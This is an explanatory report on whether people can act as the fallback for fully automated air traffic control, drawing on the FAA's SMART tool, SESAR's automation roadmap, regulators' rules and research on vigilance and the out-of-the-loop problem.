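# Situational awareness and the human fallback in fully automated air traffic control

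## What would it mean for a person to back up automated air traffic control?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and their flow orderly. Today, controllers on the ground watch the traffic on a display and send instructions to pilots. Under full automation, software would find where flight paths come too close, choose a remedy and send the instructions itself, with no controller approving them. A person might still sit at the display as the fallback, which is the person or system that keeps the aircraft apart when the main system cannot.

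Suppose such software stops while it is separating every aircraft in a busy block of airspace, but the display still shows the traffic and the radios still work. The person at the screen has to work out which aircraft are there, how high each one is and where it is going. Some are climbing or descending on instructions the software sent a minute earlier, and one may be about to pass through another's altitude. The person has to find the pairs that will come too close, judge which pair will do so first, and give pilots instructions that keep them apart without creating a new conflict. Meanwhile, more aircraft keep arriving from neighboring airspace. Two jets flying toward each other at 480 knots each get 16 nautical miles closer every minute.

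### How controllers separate traffic today

En-route control covers the part of a flight between the areas around airports. The airspace is divided into sectors, each the responsibility of one controller or a small team. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, sets out the team's jobs in *Team Position Responsibilities*. The radar controller talks to pilots, scans the radar display and issues instructions. The radar associate, called the planning controller in other countries, coordinates with neighbouring sectors, keeps flight data current and plans the flow of traffic. Both must keep aircraft safely separated. The FAA sets no absolute division of duties between them, because the tasks are the same whether one person works the sector or three.

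Controllers protect the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. The FAA's *Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum in US en-route airspace at 5 nautical miles for nearly all traffic, and 3 in some lower areas with good radar coverage. The FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet for most aircraft up to about 41,000 feet, and 2,000 feet above that. Two aircraft need to meet only one of these minimums. If they meet neither, controllers call it a loss of separation; a conflict is a loss of separation that a person or a program has predicted. Up to 41,000 feet, the rules normally have eastbound flights cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound flights at even thousands, so head-on traffic in level flight is already 1,000 feet apart. Much of the controller's remaining work involves aircraft that are climbing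 or descending, or whose paths cross at the same altitude.

Controllers change an aircraft's path by issuing a clearance, which is permission or an instruction to fly a given route, altitude, heading or speed. When they issue it by radio, the pilot reads it back and the controller listens for mistakes. They can also send it as text over data link, which all of the FAA's en-route centres now use around the clock, according to the agency's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* (2026). Once pilots have reviewed and accepted a text clearance, they can load it straight into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, according to the FAA's data communications page. Software could also send instructions over data link. A supervisor who takes over could type or talk, and would wait for the pilot's answer either way.

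Aircraft normally pass from one controller's sector to the next by handoff. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* requires the sending controller to complete the handoff before the aircraft crosses the boundary, and to resolve potential conflicts in the sending sector before the pilot changes frequency. The receiving controller sets any restrictions the aircraft needs to enter safely before accepting it. Controllers therefore normally take on traffic one aircraft at a time, after most known problems have been resolved. If the software failed, the supervisor would have to take over all the sector's traffic at once, in whatever state the software had left it.

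The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides conflict management into three layers. Strategic conflict management organises traffic in advance, separation provision is the controller's work of keeping aircraft apart in real time, and collision avoidance is the last layer.

Two safety nets back up the controller. The one on the ground, short-term conflict alert, compares aircraft tracks and warns the controller up to two minutes before a possible conflict. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for air navigation, explains in its *Guidelines for Short Term Conflict Alert* that the alert is needed because a controller's attention is selective and can miss a conflict. The alert normally proposes no solution. Controllers must immediately assess the situation and act, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic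 research partnership. Under EUROCONTROL's model policy, planners ignore the alert when they work out how much traffic a sector can hold, so that they don't use up the safety margin by adding flights.

In the aircraft, the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) warns pilots of nearby traffic 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and issues an avoidance manoeuvre, which is always vertical, at 15 to 35 seconds, according to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016). When both aircraft carry the system and both pilots follow it, the risk of collision falls by a factor of 25, according to an *ACAS Safety Letter* for flight crews and controllers. Pilots must follow it even against a controller's instruction. ICAO pressed this point on governments in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* after two wide-bodied jets, both carrying the system, nearly collided over Japan in January 2001. Both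 nets act on aircraft that are already close to danger, and neither restores order in the sector afterwards.

### The controller's picture

Controllers call their running knowledge of the traffic "the picture", and researchers call it situational awareness. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next.

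For example, a flight might be climbing through 31,000 feet while another crosses ahead at 35,000. Perception is seeing both aircraft and their altitudes, speeds and directions. Comprehension is realising that the climbing flight is cleared to 37,000 feet, so it will climb through the other's level. Projection is working out that in three minutes the two will be at the same altitude and four miles apart, and that turning the climbing flight left to avoid this would put it in front of a third aircraft.

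Endsley and Rodgers interviewed eight instructors at the FAA's academy, all former en-route controllers, and reviewed recordings of simulated traffic to list what a controller would ideally know at each level of situational awareness. The list runs from aircraft type and fuel to the effect of a reroute on the next sector's workload. Not everything on it matters at every moment, and controllers focus on the few aircraft that may conflict. But they need some awareness of the rest, if only to know that it can wait. Endsley and Rodgers describe a near-collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011 in which the controller had seen the potential conflict, became absorbed in secondary tasks, and did not mention it to the controller who took over the position. One of the pilots swerved at the last minute, and 24 people were hurt.

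Controllers need time to build a mental picture of the traffic. Predicting where an aircraft will go depends partly on having watched what it has done so far, which is why controllers brief their relief from a checklist at each change of shift. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes the same need among industrial plant operators, some of whom came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. She argued that operators keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions more than the raw readings. A controller who has just turned a flight ten degrees left knows why and knows when to turn it back, while someone watching software make the same turn has to infer the reason. How much of the picture a person keeps by watching in this way is a question for experiment. If the software then fails, the person taking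 over has no outgoing controller to brief them.

### From decision aid to full automation

The US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help. The other levels fall into a few groups, each with different implications for the person in charge.

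| Step | What the software does | What supervision amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aid (levels 2–4) | Lists possible solutions, narrows them down or suggests one | The controller still runs the traffic and judges the advice |
| Approval (level 5) | Carries out its suggestion if the controller agrees | Checking each solution before it takes effect |
| Veto (level 6) | Acts unless the controller objects within a set time | Checking against a clock, with silence as consent |
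| Report (level 7) | Acts, then informs the controller | Following decisions already made |
| Report on request or at the software's discretion (levels 8–9) | Acts, and may give no account of it | Knowing when to ask, or watching the traffic for signs |
| Autonomy (level 10) | Decides and acts without regard to the controller | No part in normal operation |

Full automation begins at the veto step, where instructions start reaching aircraft without anyone's approval and the controller becomes a supervisor. The scale applies to each function separately, so a system might detect conflicts at level 10 and resolve them at level 5. The scale covers who decides and who is informed but not who acts when the software fails, so an organisation could name a person as fallback at any level, including the highest.

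In 1997 the National Research Council wanted a person to back up the automation. It judged that automation was far from able to do the whole job, especially detecting its own failures, and it valued people's ability to cope with situations that designers had not foreseen. It also recognized that air traffic control would automate anyway, because traffic was growing and congested regions could fit in more aircraft only if each one occupied less airspace. But if the software's purpose is to space aircraft more closely than controllers can, a supervisor who stepped in would have to take over traffic that no controller would have accepted.

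### Three fallback duties

The lightest duty is to take over a single aircraft. When the software cannot resolve a case, such as a pilot who has lost cabin pressure and is descending without waiting for clearance, it passes that flight to the supervisor and continues to separate the others. The supervisor knows where to look and needs detailed awareness of only that flight, the aircraft near its likely path and the next few minutes. Looking at the display is not enough, because the supervisor also needs to know where the software may be about to move the nearby aircraft.

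Noticing that the software is wrong is a different task, because nothing points to the error. If the software overlooks a conflict, the two aircraft look like any other pair on the display until late. To catch the mistake early, a supervisor needs comprehension and projection across the entire sector, and an idea of what the software should be doing. Bainbridge considered this impossible where a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. A person can't check such decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She also cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm helps, but somebody must then notice if the alarm fails.

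Taking over a whole sector requires all three levels of awareness for every aircraft in it, and then the ability to control them. In a sector with 20 aircraft, taking back one means checking it against 19 others, while taking back all of them means checking 190 pairs. Most pairs will never come near each other, but the supervisor has to establish that while no software is managing the other aircraft. The supervisor must also learn which clearances are in force, which handoffs are half complete and which pilots are waiting for an answer. Researchers have to measure how long this takes. Handling single flights smoothly every day is little evidence that a supervisor can take over a whole sector.

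### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge gave the classic reason to doubt that supervising a system prepares anyone to take it over. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and drew on earlier studies but ran no experiment of her own.

She argues that designers regard operators as unreliable, automate as much as possible, and leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tend to be the rare and difficult cases. Without the routine work, operators lose the practice that taught them how the process behaves. Skills deteriorate without use. People retrieve knowledge of the process readily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens. So an expert who has been monitoring a plant may have become a novice by the time an alarm goes off. The alarm means something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill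 than usual and a lighter load.

Bainbridge noticed that the supervisors of her day were former manual operators who relied on skills they had learned before automation, and that their successors would lack those skills. The same point applies to air traffic control, so a trial that uses today's experienced controllers as supervisors tests the favourable case. Her concern about losing the physical skill of steadying a process, including the size and timing of each adjustment, applies less well, because someone who speaks or types clearances has less of that skill to lose.

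The obvious remedy is practice. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time in a simulator. Because a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, she argued that training has to teach general strategies. Operators stay in practice when a system fails often, but the most reliable systems give them almost no practice and may therefore need the greatest investment in training. In air traffic control, software that returned a flight to the supervisor every half hour would maintain some skill with single aircraft, but it would not prepare the supervisor to take over a whole sector.

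Bainbridge argued that a process should shut down automatically if it can stop with little loss. Her example of a process that cannot was an aircraft in flight, which a person or an automatic system must stabilise. She saw no use in a human fallback for failures that unfold within seconds. These need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She placed aircraft among the slower cases, where well-rehearsed manual responses may gain time. Whether a full sector is also one of the slower cases depends on how soon the first conflict would occur after the software stops.

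## How automated is air traffic control today, and what role do current plans give people?

In late 2026, controllers still separate the traffic in US and European en-route airspace, with help from software that points out problems and sometimes suggests solutions. The newest and most disputed system, the FAA's SMART, plans the flow of traffic hours or days ahead and does not keep individual aircraft apart. Europe has a plan, with target dates, for software that would separate aircraft by itself in some phases of flight. The role that plan gives people is hard to reconcile with relying on them as the fallback.

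### Software that advises

Besides the short-term conflict alert, many en-route controllers use conflict probes. These programs compare the planned paths of flights and flag pairs that may come too close. The American version looks up to about 20 minutes ahead. Detection is already highly automated on Sheridan's scale, but the controller still judges whether a warning matters, chooses a solution and sends it to the pilot.

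If a probe fails, the controller loses a useful warning but still knows the traffic, having issued most of the clearances that shaped it.

### What SMART computes

The FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington. According to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026), the system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to find where congestion is likely. Staff can then consider changing schedules and routes hours or days in advance. The system also uses airline schedules and airport capacity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

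The calculation compares the number of flights heading for a piece of airspace with the number its controllers can handle. If there are too many, SMART helps planners find some to reroute before congestion builds. Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow for the whole country. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Ryan (2026) confirms in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

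In ICAO's terms, SMART belongs to strategic conflict management, the layer that organises traffic in advance. Some official language makes this less clear. According to *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026), the Transportation Department presented SMART as a way to deal with potential conflicts weeks before they occur. "Conflict" here can only mean too many flights planned for the same airspace or airport, because nobody knows weeks ahead which two aircraft will pass within five miles of each other.

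SMART can still affect separation indirectly, because its recommendations influence how many aircraft reach a sector and when. A bad forecast could leave a controller with more traffic than planned. But that controller would already be working the sector when the extra flights arrived, and would receive them one at a time by handoff. Controllers know how to recognise and report this kind of overload, which is quite different from having to take over a full sector because the software has just stopped.

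The results so far are modest. When the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en-route centres on 10 November, it credited the system with 180 reroutes that saved an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, and about 30 hours of flying time saved. These figures are the agency's own, and they measure efficiency, not how well the tool performs in severe weather or with bad data.

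### What officials promised and what critics asked

A week before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would at first give controllers information and would not make operational decisions by itself. Ryan's *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) quotes him promising "a slow roll into the airspace" and tools simpler than the general-purpose models that had caused wider alarm. The FAA added that SMART does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review every recommendation. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argued to Reuters that the tool would support human judgment: "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools" (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*).

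Judging by the published procedure, the promise about who decides has been kept, but the one about pace looks weaker because SMART went from no operational use to national coverage in seven weeks.

On launch day, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called for a suspension of the FAA's new AI system in his office's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026). Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries by early October. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports that other critics thought the money was going to the wrong place because the $875 million effort would not solve the larger problems of air traffic control.

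More than two dozen lawmakers raised the most detailed objections in a letter on 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and had heard that frontline staff learned of the rollout only days before it began, or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed its usual safety risk document, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also raised the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, which they expected to be worse among overworked staff.

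One of their questions was whether controllers could override a SMART recommendation after their facility's managers had accepted it. Press accounts differ. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers can heed or ignore the recommendations, while Pope and Ryan both say local management decides. The difference is fairly small for a planning tool, because a controller separates a rerouted flight like any other. It would matter a great deal if the software issued clearances, because a supervisor might have seconds to refuse one and would need to know that refusing was allowed.

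The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but the FAA expanded the system on day 50 and did not address their questions about testing and training in its announcement. Three days later, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps departing aircraft on the ground. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, noting that the platform feeds no information directly into the air traffic control system. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, asking for proof that the system had been validated and for the safeguards that would keep air traffic control running if the software went down. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they also raised possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout.

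A SMART outage should be fairly manageable today, because traffic managers planned the flow without it until September and controllers do not need it to separate aircraft. An outage will become harder to manage if staff stop practising the older methods, or if airlines schedule more flights because they count on the tool.

### Europe's route to full automation

Europe has set dates for automating much more of its air traffic control. The European ATM Master Plan, the shared plan for modernising the continent's air traffic management (ATM), includes an automation roadmap from the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The roadmap defines four roles for people as automation increases.

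| Level | SESAR's name for the role | Who does what | Date for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Machine learning starts to support traffic-flow planning, control and airport work | By 2030 |
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Software shows the feasible options and the person makes all decisions | No separate date |
| 2 | Director | Software works out the best solution; the person improves it where necessary and has the final say | By 2035 |
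| 3 | Supervisor | The person chooses which aircraft or tasks the software handles, and can override it | No separate date |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Software works autonomously under the person's supervision and suggests a return to a lower level when it nears its limits | By 2045, in certain phases of flight |

SESAR's names for these roles can be misleading. Its "supervisor" still handles part of the traffic, in an arrangement similar to the traffic-sharing concepts developed at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre and in Germany. Its "safeguarder" watches the software run everything and steps in only when needed, which is what "supervisor" usually means under full automation.

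For 2035, SESAR plans to rely on automatic speech recognition, tools that direct the controller's attention, and better trajectory prediction to find and resolve conflicts early. A person would still approve every solution. In 2045, no person would approve solutions in the phases of flight that reach level 4. SESAR has no dated milestone for a mixed stage in between, with people approving only some solutions, although controllers could use that stage to learn which traffic the software handles well.

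By 2045, SESAR wants automation to manage both normal and abnormal situations in those phases of flight at least as well as a human would. People would concentrate on tasks and situations too complex for the software. Most routine communication would pass between machines, and voice would no longer be the main channel. Controllers could cover larger areas, and their competence would depend more on operating the system and less on knowing particular sectors.

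### Taking the hard cases is a different job from being the fallback

SESAR's plan is reasonably well suited to a case where a line of thunderstorms closes part of a sector and a dozen pilots ask for different ways around it. The software detects that the situation is beyond what its designers allowed for and alerts the safeguarder to take part. The weather has been building for half an hour, so there has been time to prepare. The software continues to separate the flights that the storm does not affect, and the safeguarder can concentrate on the rest.

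If the software itself stops on a clear day with heavy traffic, no single problem is too complex for a trained controller, but the safeguarder has to take over the whole sector. Skill at handling the thunderstorm would help only a little, because the software was handling the other aircraft during that storm.

The return to a lower level also depends on the software detecting that it is near its limits, because in SESAR's description the system identifies the risk and then suggests the change. If the software has miscalculated an aircraft's climb or is using bad position data, it may not detect a problem or suggest the change. The National Research Council doubted in 1997 that automation could detect its own failures. SESAR plans to track leading indicators to detect degradation early, which should help with gradual decline but less with sudden faults.

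Moving from level 4 to level 3 is demanding for the controller, who must then choose which aircraft the software should guide and needs an overview of the traffic to choose sensibly. At levels 1 and 2 the controller has the final say on every solution, so in a busy sector they must make decisions continuously. The roadmap's description of the safeguarder role sets no minimum warning time and no limit on how many aircraft could return to human control at once, and without those two numbers nobody can say whether a safeguarder could do the job.

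Two other features of the plan make a whole-sector takeover harder. Today's controllers qualify on particular sectors and learn where flights usually climb, which crossing points cause trouble and what controllers in neighbouring sectors expect. Someone who supervises a wider area and is competent mainly in operating the system would have less of this local knowledge if the system failed. The plan also makes voice a secondary channel, so a safeguarder might have to speak to thirty crews after months of hardly using the radio.

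SESAR wants its expectations of people to match their capabilities and limitations, and it wants training that lets controllers gain and keep the right skills. It also plans to involve the workforce early in designing new systems. These commitments are sensible, but they face the problem Bainbridge described, because people will get less practice with abnormal situations as the automation gets better at handling them.

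The plan would be consistent on a more generous reading. If software can manage abnormal situations, perhaps other software should also take over when the main system fails, as in NASA's design for automated airspace, and the safeguarder should never have to take over the whole sector. But the plan would need to state that the person is not the fallback and specify what the fallback is.

### What the regulators require

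The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper sorts AI into six levels by how much authority people keep. At levels 1A and 1B, AI supplies information or helps the person choose, and at 2A it carries out decisions under the person's direction. The person keeps full authority at all three levels. At 2B, AI decides and acts under supervision, and the person's authority becomes partial. At 3A, the person safeguards the system with limited authority and steps in when an alert sounds, while at 3B nobody supervises.

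SESAR's safeguarder is close to EASA's level 3A, and both depend on an alert. EASA's detailed guidance in that paper stops at level 2, so developers seeking approval for software that separates aircraft on its own have much less to work from than developers of software that proposes solutions to controllers. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on turning its approach into formal specifications.

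Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. This duty applies to air traffic control systems only through later aviation rules, because aviation has its own safety law. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules under that law for AI used as a safety component, but it has some freedom in how to adapt them.

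Adapting it will take some thought, because Article 14 describes a stop button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping a program that screens loan applications only leaves forms unprocessed, but if a program separating 40 aircraft is stopped, they keep flying, some toward each other. The right to stop the software is therefore of little use in a full sector unless something else can take over the traffic.

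In the US, by contrast, a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, treats AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact". Agencies must test such AI before they deploy it, assess its impact with an independent review and train operators sufficiently. The lawmakers asked in October whether the Transportation Department had put SMART in this category. The answer would show how the department interprets the rule before anyone proposes software with more authority.

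Europe set a date for the safeguarder role before it had an agreed way to test whether people can do the job, and researchers are still working one out. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a SESAR project called EHRA, funded under a 2025 call, that responds to regulatory uncertainty around automation levels 3 and 4 and the lack of standard measures of human performance and safety. The project is meant to measure how advanced automation affects vigilance, fatigue, workload, situational awareness and cognitive skills, and to examine liability, licensing, certification and insurance.

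### AI in the controller's seat

Most SESAR and FAA work keeps the controller in charge and adds tools. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air navigation company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is investigating whether AI agents could control traffic themselves. These agents are programs that observe the traffic, choose clearances and issue them to simulated aircraft.

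The team built a digital twin of UK en-route airspace, a simulation of the real airspace that includes uncertainty about how aircraft will fly. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), it runs about ten times faster than real time for the whole London area control centre, 50 times faster for an individual sector and up to 200 times faster in the simplest scenarios. At 50 times real speed, a software agent could practise on a year of one sector's traffic in just over a week.

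Many academic studies test such agents on simplified problems, such as a few aircraft in level flight. Bluebird's researchers wanted a test that controllers would recognise, so they adapted the *Basic* course that NATS gives to new trainees. The course follows core requirements from the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. NATS training specialists wrote scenarios by hand, some for learning and others for final assessment, to test the core skills of tactical control. The simulation also computes performance measures as it runs, and controllers can comment on an agent's decisions.

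*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents trials with this framework, the project's latest step. The test is much closer to real work than the usual puzzles, but the researchers say it falls well short of full operational control. Human trainees who pass the course still need more training, including supervised work with live traffic. An agent that passed would have shown that it knows the fundamentals, but not that it could run a busy London sector while dealing with storms, radio problems and a pilot who misheard an altitude.

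Controllers in the simulation can take control of individual aircraft while an agent works in the same exercise, and can see the agent's planned manoeuvres if it supplies them. Taking over individual aircraft is the lightest of the fallback duties, and the plans make it easier by showing where neighbouring traffic is due to go. In a harder test, researchers could stop the agent without warning during a busy scenario and leave the controller with every aircraft. The result would be more useful for assessing the human fallback than the agent's own scores.

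### What controllers' associations want

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the union for US controllers, objected to how SMART was developed, telling Daleo that it had taken no part in the system's design, testing or implementation. Its complaint is about consultation and is not a position on full automation. Involving controllers also has practical value for safety, because they know which parts of the job the written procedures leave out. SESAR's plan to involve the workforce from the early stages of design is a better model.

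The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has a long-standing policy that automation should support controllers, who should keep overall control of the system, and that safeguards should ensure they remain active users. It also holds that a controller should not be liable for a loss of separation that results from an automated system's resolution advice.

A union has an interest in keeping its members at the centre of the work, so the policy alone proves little about safety. But IFATCA's distinction between active and passive users matches the difference between SESAR's levels 2 and 4. A director who improves and approves each solution has a reason to think about the traffic every few minutes, while a safeguarder may have no such reason for hours and could still be expected to know where the aircraft are.

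## Why does supervising automation weaken a controller's grasp of the traffic?

People who only watch a machine do a task tend to notice faults later, and handle them less well, than people who do it themselves. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". SA Technologies, the engineer Mica Endsley's firm, splits the problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding what state it is in. If the software stopped while a sector was full, the supervisor would have to do both before sending the first clearance.

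The causes that put a controller out of the loop work at different speeds. Attention can fade within an hour or two, while skills take months or years to decay. Most experiments with controllers use runs of an hour or less, so they provide better evidence about the faster causes than the slower ones.

### Fading attention and growing trust

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. When it fades, perception suffers first. The supervisor looks at the display without noticing that a descending aircraft has levelled off early, and so cannot understand the change or project its effects.

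Estimates of how long vigilance lasts vary widely. Bainbridge cited research that put the limit at about half an hour. For the FAA, Willems and Truitt (1999) reviewed studies of radar and sonar monitoring in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*. They found that performance usually dropped only after a long time, such as two hours, although one experiment had recorded a drop much sooner. The amount of traffic can also affect how long vigilance lasts, so a watch that is safe in one sector may be too long in another.

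Trust in the software builds more slowly. A supervisor who has checked a thousand of its solutions without finding an error has good reason to check fewer of the next thousand. *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* (Claudatos, 2018) describes complacency as a gradual acceptance of automated results without verifying them. Complacency mainly damages comprehension. The supervisor sees two aircraft but takes the lack of a warning to mean that they will pass safely.

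Claudatos also reports an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in which people managed a simulated life-support system with varying amounts of help from software. Those with the most help spent the least time checking it, and their workload jumped the most when a fault returned them to manual control. The task differs greatly from air traffic control, but the same pattern would be worrying there.

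Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a program that looked for conflicts in simulated "free flight", a 1990s proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. When the program was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the program was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without its help.

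That second result rests on 20 controllers and a single conflict, and statistically it is only a trend (p = 0.14, where researchers usually want less than 0.05). It also comes from a test of a decision aid. A supervisor of full automation has less reason to look for conflicts than someone using an aid, so misplaced trust could have a larger effect under full automation, though Metzger and Parasuraman did not test that.

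### Decisions the controller did not make

People remember what they have done themselves better than what someone else has done for them. Willems and Truitt cite laboratory experiments from the 1960s and 1970s that found this, and Hopkin's (1988) argument that controllers understand the traffic partly by acting on it. If so, supervising automation should weaken comprehension and projection.

Some evidence suggests that taking tasks away from controllers does not weaken their grasp of the traffic. In studies from the early 1990s, controllers thought as well or better without the paper flight strips on which they keep notes about each aircraft, apparently because they had less to do. But they still made every decision, so the studies are limited evidence about controllers who only supervise automation.

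In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how losing control affects awareness. They automated a laboratory navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a choice. They varied how much of each decision the person kept, and then made the program fail. When awareness was low, people took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived the information but had not worked out what it meant. People who kept more control lost less awareness, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from active to passive processing of information.

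The participants were not controllers, and the task was much simpler than running a sector. Still, the result prompted interest in having people and software share decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes these intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. In SESAR's terms, this favors the director role over the safeguarder role.

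Willems and Truitt tested 16 working controllers from 12 US en-route centres. Each worked four half-hour runs in a fictional high-altitude sector that was easy to learn. They controlled the traffic as usual in two runs, and in the other two they watched aircraft cross the sector without their help while handoffs went through automatically. An aircraft entered every two minutes in the quiet runs and every minute in the busy ones.

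An experimenter phoned the controller with a question six times in each run. Some questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and others were about the future, such as which of two would reach an intersection first. The display stayed on, so the controller could always look up the answer, and the time they took to answer measured how well they already knew the traffic.

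When controllers watched busy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as in any other condition. In quiet traffic, watching did not slow them down. Overwork can't explain the delay, because in busy traffic they picked up the phone sooner and rated their workload lower when watching than when controlling. At the end of each run, they had to return the aircraft labels to their last positions on the display, and they placed more correctly after controlling than after watching. That difference did not depend significantly on how busy the traffic was.

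The controllers didn't notice the difference and rated their own awareness about the same in both roles. This may be the most troubling result for anyone planning a human fallback, because a supervisor who feels well informed sees no reason to ask for help or check the traffic more closely.

Neither the role nor the traffic level, however, affected how fast controllers answered questions about the future. This is odd if projection is supposed to be the most fragile level of awareness. One likely explanation is that these aircraft behaved predictably, so controllers could work out the answer from the display when the phone rang.

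Slow answers matter mainly if they mean that controllers take longer to notice conflicts. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested this in 2001 with 18 controllers, again in simulated free flight. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a summary of the experiment that puts the number of controllers at 14, reports that traffic averaged 11 aircraft in the moderate scenarios and 17 in the busy ones. In one role, the controllers found conflicts and resolved them with clearances, while in the other they only clicked a button to report them.

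On average, controllers detected conflicts 251 seconds ahead when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were watching. Watching caused no delay in moderate traffic, but in the busy scenarios watchers were almost two minutes slower.

Controllers who only watched the traffic detected conflicts later than those in charge of it, but they did not miss significantly more of them. The number of aircraft mattered more than the role. Controllers missed 15% of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in busy traffic, which had 17 aircraft on unstructured routes. Even controllers who were fully in charge missed most conflicts in the busy traffic.

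Controllers remembered 17% of the aircraft's altitudes after controlling and 6% after watching, a marginal difference. Controllers don't normally memorise altitudes, so these low figures are less alarming than they look. Other research that Willems and Truitt describe found that controllers often forget the exact numbers but still know that one aircraft is above another, which is what they need for separation.

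Both experiments used free flight as a stand-in for full automation. The controllers watched pilots who kept their own aircraft apart, with no central program to supervise. The controller doesn't make the decisions in either situation, but people may not watch a single program with a ten-year safety record the way they watch 17 separate crews. The airspace was also unfamiliar to Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers, who might have closed some of the gap with practice.

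### Aircraft that move without explanation

A supervisor can be alert and sceptical and still lose track of the traffic if the software doesn't show what it is doing. The missing feedback may be about the aircraft, such as why one has turned, or about the software, such as which mode it is in. SA Technologies gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew had entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation was correctly following an instruction that the crew didn't realise they had given.

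*Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997) measured what happens when controllers don't know why aircraft are changing course. Ten controllers from the Jacksonville centre in Florida worked simulated traffic from one of the centre's sectors under four sets of rules. In the first, aircraft followed the usual routes and procedures. In the second, they flew direct routes but needed permission to deviate. In the third, pilots could deviate freely if they announced it, and in the fourth they didn't have to announce it. The researchers froze each run at four random moments and questioned the controllers about the traffic.

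When pilots had more freedom, controllers were aware of fewer aircraft. For the aircraft they did know about, their comprehension and projection declined more than their perception. They were less sure which sector a flight would enter next, how the weather would affect it, and whether it was following its clearance. A supervisor is in a similar position when the software turns a flight and they can't tell whether the turn is finished or is the first step of a longer plan.

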